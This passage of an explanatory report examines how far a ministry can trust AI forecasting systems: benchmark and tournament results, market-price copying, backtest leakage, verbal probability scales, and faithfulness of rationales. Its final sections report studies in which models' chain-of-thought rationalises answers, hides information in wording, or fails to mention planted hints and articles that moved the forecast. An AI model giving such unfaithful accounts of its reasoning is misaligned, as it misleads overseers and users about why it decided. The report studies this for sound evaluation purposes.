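A more widely reported result came from the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours, by his own estimate. The Hindustan Times points out that entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Telling the Future compares such placings to exhibition results. The Cup also gave the most points to entrants whose forecasts were closest to the outcome for the longest time, which presumably helps a bot that can check the news every night. That persistence is useful to a ministry too, but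 it isn't the same as better judgment on a given day.

### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants a market price that is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due. A system can get a respectable score by repeating that price. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment thinks the July announcement left open whether the leading systems forecast independently or only restate the market's forecast.

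Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price, using data up to 11 August. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests, which makes some entries look good by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price. If none of those had real skill beyond it, chance would still make about two appear to beat it. Two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

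Dominus argues that these two should be read without the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it had topped the same leaderboard.

The test is also somewhat harsher than Dominus's summary suggests. Dominus describes the price that entrants were shown, but the test's scores use the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than if they had copied it.

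Access to the market price can greatly improve a weak forecaster's score. The Institute ran its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, still below the 70.93 they would have got by copying the price. These were plain models without Cassi's research tools, so the result doesn't show that Cassi's system would do as badly without the price.

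Copying market prices can't explain why Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, who also saw the prices and mentioned them in some of their written reasons. The scoring also subtracts the market's own error, so an entrant can rank above the market only by being more accurate than it. The reanalysis does change the meaning of parity, because on market questions both sides started from someone else's good forecast. If a busy market on the strait existed, the ministry could read the price for free. It needs an AI system most when there is no such market, and ForecastBench's market questions are poor evidence about that case. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence, since the standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots contains no price, although a bot may come across one while searching.

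Betting profits would be direct evidence that a system can beat market prices, but the two gains reported by the Hindustan Times may owe a lot to luck. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000, which could easily happen by chance over one summer. A developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the most successful of a great many traders will include some very lucky ones.

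### Tests on past events

Live tests are slow, so developers also test their systems on past events, withholding information from after a chosen date. The Hindustan Times describes start-ups that rerun the same questions as often as they like, changing the instructions or the data each time. The results arrive within hours instead of months, but information about the outcomes can still reach the system.

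Leakage can occur because the model learned the outcome from its training text, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not reliably prevent this. A search may also return an article updated after the event, or a page with the wrong date. Tuning can cause a similar distortion even when no later information reaches the model. A developer who keeps every change that improves the score on the same 200 questions ends up with a system partly fitted to those answers.

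Small leaks matter because the best forecasters' scores are close together. On ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median, and they found leakage in 1.65% of the search results. A system as accurate as the superforecasters would also reach 0.108 if leaks gave it the answers to about 3% of the questions. It is hard to say whether leakage had that large an effect, since one question draws on many search results and a leaked page may not reveal the outcome. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that ForecastBench's live rounds avoid this problem because the outcomes are not yet known when the models answer.

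In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts with those of the market and superforecasters. The test used past US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, from November 2024 onwards, and restricted what the AI could know at each date. Good Judgment, which supplied the superforecasters, reports that the AI matched the market but did not beat it. In explaining its forecast for the April 2026 decision, the AI wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

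Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is from September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% before it moved up. The cut happened, but this is very weak evidence that they forecast better. A 100% forecast that comes true scores 0 and a 92% forecast scores 0.0064, so they gained very little, and they would have scored 1 if the cut had not happened. The Federal Reserve also decides on rates only about eight times a year, so the whole test covers little more than a dozen decisions. If twelve events each had a true probability of 92%, all twelve would happen 37% of the time, and a forecaster who had said 100% for each would then have a perfect score.

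The finding about the AI is more useful to a planner. Where a deep market exists, a forecasting system may mostly repeat the market's forecast and add reasons. If so, agreement between the system's forecast and the market price gives an official little independent confirmation.

### Which of the ministry's questions the record covers

The evidence is strongest for questions like those in the tests, which resolve within a few months under a clear rule and get plenty of news coverage. The ministry might ask whether fewer than forty grain ships will pass through the strait next month, or whether insurers will charge more in March than they do now. On such questions, a leading system deserves roughly as much trust as a professional forecaster. A ministry whose officials have never had their forecasts scored should probably give the system's forecasts more weight than theirs, unless they have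 relevant information that the system lacks.

The question behind the 20% forecast only partly resembles the questions in the forecasting record. The ministry has defined closure precisely, and a year is not very distant, though it is about three times the length of the Metaculus Cup. A closure would also break with the status quo. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved "no", and the standard prompt for its own bots includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. A system can do well across such questions and still be bad at spotting the rare month when things change quickly. The record is a reason to take the 20% seriously, but it can't show whether the right figure is 12% or 30%.

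For decisions that depend on the 2040s, such as building a port on another coast, there is hardly any record at all. Researchers can't wait decades for results, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay based on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, mentions only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, all of them by people. A forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years. He may be right, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test it. (Forecasts of what would happen if the ministry took some action raise problems of their own.)

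Questions about AI are harder still. Suppose the ministry wants to know whether AI-guided sea drones will let a small militia close the strait by 2031. The answer depends partly on how fast AI improves, and according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. The essay's latest example is from the summer of 2026, when they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, within the year. Forecasters may also have underestimated how fast AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment reports that in the February survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Five months later, AI had likely matched that score, though matching it is a lower bar than beating it.

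Forecasters disagree about what to learn from these misses. Some regard them as one large error. AI capabilities tend to advance together, so someone who underestimated the general pace from 2022 to 2026 would have been wrong on dozens of questions at once, and the next error could go the other way. Others suspect the method of starting from a base rate and adjusting a little, which works well in most fields but may fail in one where steady growth in computing power keeps producing things that have no precedent. The record so far isn't enough to tell which view is right, because questions that share a cause provide little independent evidence about a forecaster, as when one war settles 25 of them.

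The ministry can't solve the problem by telling the system to assume rapid progress. The Institute's staff said this instruction makes a model raise its estimates on everything related to AI without working out what rapid progress would imply. For the drone question, planning for a wide range of probabilities would be safer than relying on the system's single figure.

The ministry can also start a record of its own. This year it could put fifty short questions about ships, insurance and diplomatic visits to both the system and its officials, and score all the answers. The scores would begin to show whether the system or the officials follow events in that region more accurately, though they would not settle whether the strait has a 20% chance of closing.

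## How readers understand a stated probability

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the policy planning head, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

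Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, he recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. They had worked over the sentence together and approved it without noticing that they disagreed about whether an invasion was likely. They would have seen the disagreement at once if they had used a number.

Some phrases are much vaguer than others. In a survey of analysts and policy officials published by the CIA, only about half of each group put "serious possibility" within ten percentage points of the group's most common answer. For "unlikely", about 80% did, and the most common answer in both groups was 20%. If the grain ministry's AI system had written "unlikely" instead of 20%, most of these readers would have understood it. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed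 among themselves that a plan had about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy in writing that it had a "fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

### An official scale of words

Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings of phrases that express probability. They began with eleven phrases, decided that the distinctions were too fine for the evidence they usually had, and settled on five. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers in front of it. Many colleagues thought this gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

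The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, later imposed one. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, gives analysts two sets of terms for expressing likelihood and strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
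| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The ministry's 20% falls on the boundary between two bands, so an analyst could call closure either "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The bands are also too wide for deciding whether to buy the reserve, which costs 12 million. "Very unlikely" covers both a 6% and a 19% chance of closure. Going without the reserve costs an average of 4.8 million at 6% and 15.2 million at 19%, so the reserve is worth buying at 19% but not at 6%.

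A scale of probability words also works only if readers know it and the words fit the probabilities assigned to them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) tested scales based on evidence about how readers interpret the terms. People understood these scales better than the ones American and British intelligence bodies then used. A ministry that already has a number can avoid most of these problems by printing it next to the word.

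### Probability, confidence and severity

Even when a forecast gives a number, readers tend to confuse how likely an event is, how bad it would be, and how firm the basis for the estimate is. For the ministry, the probability is the 20% chance that the strait closes within a year, and the severity is the 80 million that a closure would cost without the reserve. Confidence in the 20% depends on things like how many comparable straits the system found and whether it had any reporting from one of the coastal states.

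Two forecasts of 20% can deserve very different confidence. One might come from a long record of similar disputes, and no news expected this month would change it much. The other might depend on a diplomatic cable due next week, which will raise the probability to 50% if the news is bad and lower it to 5% if it is good. If the chance of bad news is one in three, today's probability is ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 5% = 20%. A ministry that has to decide today, and cares only about its average costs, should treat both forecasts alike. If it can wait a week, the cable could save it from buying a reserve it doesn't need.

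ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried minister who reads "We have high confidence that the strait is unlikely to close" may think the strait is almost certain to stay open. "We have low confidence that the strait will close" is worse, because it could mean either that closure is improbable or that the evidence is poor. A confidence level needs an explanation even when it has its own sentence. A research note from the US National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it. ODNI now asks analysts to describe the basis for their confidence and, where appropriate, to name developments that would change the judgment. The ministry could ask the same of an AI system.

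Words like "serious" and "risk" can mix how bad an event would be with how likely it is. Some readers of the 1951 estimate may have taken "serious" to describe an invasion rather than its odds. An official who hears that the strait is a "serious risk" can't tell whether that means a 20% chance of losing 80 million or a 2% chance of losing 800 million. The average loss is 16 million in both cases, but the larger loss might ruin a country that could absorb the smaller one.

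### Do numbers make officials reckless?

Many intelligence officials have resisted numbers because they fear that a percentage makes guesswork look scientific. According to a CIA article, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. By 2015, however, the agency was telling analysts in its guidance not to use percentages to express likelihood.

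In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether the fear is justified. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to local security forces. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the probabilities in words or as percentages. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

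Percentages did not make people more willing to act. Among 1,458 online participants, average support was 0.45 points lower with percentages. Among 199 officials on a military education programme, average support fell from 5.33 to 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. But among 208 officials at another programme, who saw all three kinds of proposal, support fell by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily have been due to chance.

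The larger effect on officials seems to depend heavily on one story. The group of 199 saw only a version of the hostage rescue in which the odds were middling, and that version also produced the biggest drop in the other group. In the wording with percentages, the raid had a 35% chance of harming civilians. In the wording without them, such harm was "unlikely", which people typically read as about 16%, according to a review that Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper. Participants who saw percentages may therefore have thought they were judging a riskier raid. (Those who saw words also got a diagram of the terms in order, which may have reduced the difference.)

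The experiment is decent evidence that percentages don't make officials rash. It is less clear how percentages would affect a decision about grain, where buying the reserve is the cautious option. An official who became more careful after seeing a number might buy the reserve or ask for another month of analysis.

A further experiment by the same researchers gives more reason for concern, because it tested people who produce probabilities rather than read them. Participants answered 35 questions, mostly about facts such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven set phrases. After the researchers converted all the answers to a common scale, the Brier scores of officials who used percentages were 14% worse on average, because they chose more extreme probabilities than their knowledge justified. The difference was not significant among the more accurate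 half of participants.

This matters if the ministry's officials write down their own estimates before they see the AI's, which is necessary for measuring how much they rely on it. Some of them will probably write 2% or 95% when they should write 15% or 80%. The problem seems fairly easy to reduce. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

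### When the unlikely event happens

A single closure of the strait can't show that the system was wrong, though somebody in the ministry will say it does. Kent anticipated this complaint. He attached a note explaining to readers that if his office called it "unlikely" that Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, there was still about a 25% chance that he would.

The closure should still reduce trust somewhat. Suppose that the officials had given an 80% chance to the system being sound, meaning that events it puts at 20% happen 20% of the time. They gave the other 20% to its being faulty, so that such events happen 40% of the time. After the closure, the probability that the system is sound is

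0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 67%

That is a modest fall from 80%, but trust would fall further after a more extreme forecast. If the system had put closure at 2%, and events that a faulty system puts at 2% happen 20% of the time, the same closure would cut the officials' trust to 29%.

People probably react more strongly than this when a machine seems to have made a mistake, going by Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion. A ministry that tracks ten independent risks, each at 20%, has an 89% chance of seeing at least one of them happen within the year. If its officials are willing to drop the system after one surprise, they will almost certainly end up dropping it, however good it is. They would do better to agree in advance how bad its record must be before they stop using it.

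Blaming forecasters for surprises also encourages vague language. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser discuss "elastic redefinition", in which analysts who used vague words reinterpret them once the outcome is known. The seller of a system that had described closure as a "serious possibility" could claim credit if the strait closed and escape blame if it stayed open. If the ministry punishes only those who give numbers, sellers and analysts will have a reason to avoid giving them.

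### What models mean by "unlikely"

Even when an AI system gives its forecast as a number, its rationale usually contains many words such as "likely" and "possible". AI systems also have to interpret those words in the reports they read.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and some small ones, to put a number on each of eleven expressions of probability ten times. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave about the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models' numbers tended to be higher. The gap was widest for "possible", which models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%.

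A planner who reads "closure is unlikely" in a rationale may therefore infer a somewhat lower probability than the model would assign to the word. There is only thin evidence that this bias is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, although Petridis and colleagues' abstract singles out the negative words. The difference averaged 2.1 points when models gave only a number, and it was not significant when they also had to explain their answer. The researchers call it suggestive. Their human averages also come from studies done long before language models, and people may use the words differently now.

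Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Always answering 50% would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse. Good models therefore use these words fairly consistently, but an error of five points is enough to matter when the forecast is 20% and the reserve is worth buying at 19% but not at 6%.

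These tests used words on their own. According to Petridis and colleagues, earlier research found that a model gives the same expression a higher number when it describes a statement the model rates as true. People show the same bias to a much smaller degree. If the finding holds, a system that already rates closure of the strait as likely may read an analyst's "closure is likely" as a stronger warning than the analyst intended. Officials who feed their own reports into a forecasting system should write the probabilities as numbers.

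### What readers learn about a model's accuracy

Readers also use a model's wording to judge whether it knows what it is talking about. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works, using exam and trivia questions. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities that it assigned internally to possible answers. Participants saw only the written answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. (Confidence here means the probability of being right, rather than the firmness of the basis for a probability.)

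The models' internal confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the correct answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability, but little of it reached the participants.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This overestimate is harder to generalise because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and only about half of the exam answers were correct. People used to better answers would look overconfident on such a test even if their trust were reasonable in everyday use. But the choice of questions can't explain why participants were so poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

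Longer answers made the overconfidence worse. In a further experiment, the researchers had the models write a long explanation, a short one, or a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths of the long and short versions were 115 and 34 words, while the bare statements had about nine. Participants were more confident in the longer versions but no better at spotting the correct answers. By this evidence, officials should not trust the 20% forecast more because it came with two pages of reasons instead of two lines. (Whether good reasons help them decide is another question.)

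Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with low confidence. In this subset, participants' confidence tracked accuracy better, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so even when they recognised a doubtful answer, they had nothing better to replace it with. An official who can check a doubtful answer with the port authority would be better placed to correct it.

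The models in these experiments were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. A review that Petridis and colleagues cite still describes the confidence models express in words as less reliable than their internal probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Forecasts also differ from trivia answers because a forecast of 20% already expresses uncertainty about the strait, though the reader may not learn how firm the 20% is.

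### Does the spread between drafts measure confidence?

Systems that draft each forecast several times seem to offer a way to measure that firmness. Suppose the ministry's system made ten drafts that averaged 31%, which its correction then lowered to 20%. The forecast would look solid if the drafts all lay between 29% and 33%, and shaky if they ranged from 10% to 60%.

This makes some sense because drafts differ partly in the articles and base rates they use, so a wide spread can show that the forecast depends on choices the evidence doesn't settle. Petridis and colleagues' results fit this idea, since the models' answers varied most for "possible", the word people also disagree about most.

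However, the spread does not measure how uncertain the event is. Ten drafts about a coin toss should all give 50%, with no spread, although nobody knows how the coin will land. The spread also depends on settings unrelated to the strait. Developers can turn down the randomness in a model's output, which brings the drafts closer together without adding any evidence. Instructions also affect the spread. Several leading models gave nearly the same number for "possible" every time, but their answers varied much more when Petridis and colleagues also asked for an explanation.

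A wide spread sometimes means only that a run went wrong. When asked to explain its numbers, the small model GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a high probability, apparently because it had reversed the scale. gpt-oss-20b once put "almost certain" at 1% because it was judging how often the question's text would occur in ordinary writing. A planner would want to know about such failures, but they are not evidence about shipping.

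A narrow spread can be more misleading, because drafts from one model can share an error. Asking for explanations made most of the models in Petridis and colleagues' study more consistent, but their numbers stayed too high compared with people's. Suppose all ten drafts share an error of typically 10 points, and each adds an independent error of typically 5 points. An official who sees only the drafts will notice the spread from the independent errors but not the shared error. If she treats the drafts as ten independent forecasts, she will estimate the typical error of their average as 5/√10, or 1.6 points. The actual figure is √(10² + 5²/10), or 10.1 points.

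A wide spread is therefore a good reason to read the drafts and find out where they differ, but a narrow one is only weak reassurance. The ministry would learn more from drafts that use different models, separate searches and reworded questions, since these are less likely to share every error. It could also add the spread for each of the fifty short questions to its own record, and check at the end of the year whether the forecasts with the widest spreads scored worst.

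## What it means to explain a forecast

A minister who asks why the strait has a 20% chance of closing could want any of three answers. The first explains what could cause a closure: two coastal states are quarrelling over fishing rights, and an arrest at sea could lead to a blockade. The second explains how the AI system produced the number: it averaged ten draft forecasts to get 31%, and a correction lowered the result to 20%. The third lists the evidence for the number, such as a count of past closures and two insurers' bulletins.

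People in the ministry need these answers for different purposes. A diplomat looks for causes, because they suggest where pressure might prevent a closure. The official who decides how much weight to give the forecast needs to know the process that produced it. An analyst with a new report from the port needs to know the sources, because adjusting the forecast for news the system has already used would count that news twice.

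A rationale can provide one of these without the others. An account of the fishing dispute could be accurate but have had no effect on the probability. A full log of drafts and corrections would show how the probability was reached but wouldn't explain the dispute, and a list of good sources doesn't show how much each one changed the forecast. The causal account is the hardest to check, because scoring covers only the probability. If an unforeseen mutiny closes the strait, the 20% forecast gets the same Brier score as if the fishing dispute had closed it.

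### Four reasons for 7%

FutureSearch forecast a 7% chance that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. The question was about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. Astral Codex Ten printed the system's short rationale in full. The rationale describes, under four headings, a chain of requirements that must all be met. The table separates what the system reported as fact from what it concluded.

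| Subject | Observations | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Over 200 viruses cause colds; 50 years of vaccine work have failed; rhinovirus infections fell only modestly during the COVID lockdowns | This attempt will probably fail too (implied) |
| Schedule | The project expects to sell products in five to seven years or more, on under $500 million | Little time remains for trials, approval and mass use; the budget is probably far too small |
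| Adoption | A 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant drop in infections | Few people will keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness |
| Measurement | The US has no routine count of colds; the pandemic distorted the 2020–2026 baseline | A real halving might be hard to demonstrate |

A reader can accept the observations and still reject an inference. Products normally go on sale after trials and approval, so the project's schedule would put them on the market in the early 2030s. People would then have several years to adopt them, which is tight, but less so than the rationale suggests.

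The reasons also don't explain why the forecast is 7% rather than 3% or 15%. If the four requirements were independent and equally likely, each would need a 51% chance to give 7% overall. At 42% each the result would be 3%, and at 62% it would be 15%. Nothing in the text favours 51% over the other two. The wording suggests a much lower forecast, since a reader who gave each requirement a 20% chance would get 0.16%. A 7% forecast therefore implies that some of the requirements are likelier than they sound or that they tend to be met together, as they might be if a very effective spray also sold well.

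The rationale ends with the claim that the target is extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so much of the 7% may come from futures in which AI speeds up medicine. The rationale doesn't give a probability for such an acceleration, or for a halving of colds if it came. If the system put these at 20% and 30%, this path would contribute six of the seven percentage points, and anyone tracking the forecast would have reason to watch AI research more closely than vaccine trials.

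Preseen's system gave 8.8% on the same question, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. These forecasts support FutureSearch's 7% a little, though all three forecasters probably drew on the same public facts. They don't show that FutureSearch's four reasons produced its number. The rationale explains well why colds are hard to halve, and its list of evidence is useful, but it explains almost nothing about the 7%.

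### Three systems on one question

Comparing the reasons several systems give can be more informative. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by political scientists who monitor American democracy, includes forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Its companion page, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), publishes the reasons as each system supplied them.

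One question was whether a senior US military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. Preseen gave 100%, FutureSearch 99% and Mantic 24%, and their rationales explain the gap. In January 2026, former vice admiral Nancy Lacore had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the question's criteria. Preseen and FutureSearch cited her candidacy, but Mantic's rationale did not discuss it, although Mantic made its forecast in June, when the news was five months old.

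An official who had only the numbers might have averaged them and got 74% for something that had already happened. With the reasons, she could check one fact and discard the 24%. Human forecasters on Metaculus were at 7%, and Metaculus settled the question as "yes" after the AI systems pointed out the case. (Mantic's system may have found the candidacy and decided that it didn't count, but its rationale gives no sign of this.)

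Other gaps between forecasts came from the rule for settling the question. On whether any state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, Preseen gave 98%, FutureSearch 61% and Mantic 5%. Bright Line Watch attributes the high figures to readings of past events that it did not find strong enough to settle the question. The reasons show where the forecasts disagree but not which is right. An official can still learn from them that she needs a lawyer to interpret the rule rather than a better theory of state politics.

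A lot of the disagreement between people and AI systems seems to have been of these two kinds. For the 2025–2026 questions, the correlation between Metaculus's forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30. For 2027–2028, when no event could have happened yet, it was 0.88. Some of that rise comes from events that had already occurred once and that everyone expected to happen again, but without them the correlation was still 0.65.

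Reasons are less conclusive when the disagreement is about the future. For example, the systems differed over whether to take the base rate for investigations of political opponents from the decades since Watergate or from 2025–2026 alone. If a rationale includes this choice, the reader can see why the forecast is high or low, but not which period is the better guide. Readers also can't see from a single rationale the differences that appear only across many questions. FutureSearch's 2027–2028 forecasts, for instance, averaged 42%, compared with 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen.

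Preseen's rationales averaged 1,513 words, FutureSearch's 404 and Mantic's 220. Preseen's often divided the future into scenarios and gave each a probability, which is more useful than length because a reader can redo the calculation. But even a brief rationale can expose a mistake. Bright Line Watch also asked forecasters what would follow if certain events had occurred, and one FutureSearch rationale showed that the system had not assumed the event. The political scientists who answered the same questions gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how many of them made the same mistake.

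### Plausible and faithful rationales

A rationale is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it names the considerations that actually produced the probability. The grain ministry can judge only plausibility by reading the rationale, because a system could reach 20% on other grounds and then write a sensible paragraph about insurers.

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explanation can be convincing while containing little about how the forecast was made. Language models explained statistical forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Each model wrote some explanations using a breakdown of how much each input had moved the forecast, and others using only the inputs, the forecast and the statistical model's accuracy. The explanations scored an average of 4.28 out of 5 with the breakdown and 4.24 without it, although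 the breakdown helped somewhat on usefulness to experts. Two language models did the scoring, and one of them had also written some of the explanations, so human readers might have noticed more of a difference.

Most leading language models now write out their working before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This looks like a record of the process, but Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

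- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Researchers can detect this by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the text mentions the cue.
- The model uses the text as room for computation that the words don't describe. Altering or cutting the text then affects the answer differently from what its meaning would suggest.
- The exact wording carries hidden information. Paraphrasing the text then makes performance worse, even though the meaning is the same.

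A planner often sees only a rationale written from the chain of thought and the drafts. That rationale can leave out something the chain of thought revealed.

### Running the tests on a forecast

The ministry could adapt some of these tests without access to the model's internals. Suppose the rationale cites a bulletin in which insurers withdraw their cover. An official removes the bulletin from the source file, turns off web search so that the system can't find it again, reruns the system and compares the two forecasts. If the forecast stays at 20%, the bulletin contributed little or another source contained the same news.

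She also needs several runs of each version. If single forecasts typically vary by 5 points and she averages three runs of each version, the difference between the two averages will be off by about 4 points by chance. With ten runs of each, that falls to about 2 points.

Reversing a fact is a stronger test than removing it. If the official rewrites the bulletin so that the insurers keep their cover, the forecast should fall. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) applies the same idea to the reasoning. A second model rewrites one intermediate step at a time so that it states something different, and the researchers look at the effect on the answer. The score for each question is the share of steps that pass. Changing a source shows whether the forecast depends on the evidence, while changing a step shows whether it depends on the written reasoning.

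To plant a cue, the official adds a remark that should carry no weight, such as that the deputy minister expects 40%. If the forecast rises and the rationale discusses only ships and insurers, it has left out something that moved the number. (How much forecasts shift with such remarks is a separate problem.)

A fourth test is whether the explanation helps someone predict the system's answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a second model is given a question, the first model's answer and its explanation, and must predict the first model's answer to an altered question. It is told not to just work out the correct answer, since the first model makes mistakes. An official could run a similar test by reading the rationale, writing down what she thinks the system would say if the coastal states signed a fishing agreement, and then asking it. If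 the rationale doesn't improve her predictions, she has learned little from it about how the system reaches its numbers.

### How often models disclose what moved them

In early tests, models usually didn't acknowledge planted hints that changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a previous study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, though both models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and a model's family and training predicted it better than its size did. When the hint was a suggestion that invited flattery, models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

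These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a simpler keyword count, the hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, although final answers usually leave out most of the working anyway. Either way, a planner who receives only the final answer will miss much of what the model disclosed in its thinking text.

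Exam questions differ greatly from geopolitical ones, but Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on forecasts in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied a small model trained for forecasting, which received a set of news articles with each question. They removed one article at a time, 1,303 times in all, and compared averages of three runs. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five points. In 107 of those, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs on identical articles.

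That 23% may be too high, because some five-point shifts between averages of three runs are probably due to chance, and a chance shift needn't come with a change in reasoning. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by the overlap of words and characters, which could miss a change to a single decisive sentence. But the overall pattern isn't reassuring, because the rank correlation between how far the forecast moved and how far the reasoning changed was only 0.22.

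Planting a fake article gave a very different result. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 12. A planner can still use a model that is easily fooled but open about its evidence, because an official can look up a false article cited in the rationale. The result may differ from the one for planted hints because a news article is legitimate evidence for a forecast, while a hint about an exam answer is not. Sarfati and colleagues caution that the rates for removed and planted articles have different denominators and can't be compared directly.

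They also made a larger model from the same family answer without any reasoning. It gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions in the main test set, with nearly the same confidence, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. Much of the written reasoning therefore seems to support an answer that the model would have given anyway. This is less likely to be true of a system that searches as it goes, because its reasoning determines which evidence it sees. The prompt in this experiment contained all the articles from the start.

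The evidence on the newest commercial models is mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's internal tests show less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models, while OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful in some situations than an earlier model's. As of October 2026, no leading developer had published results from a full set of faithfulness tests, and those that published some results used different methods. A ministry therefore can't yet choose a forecasting system by comparing developers' faithfulness results.

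### Forecasts with visible arithmetic

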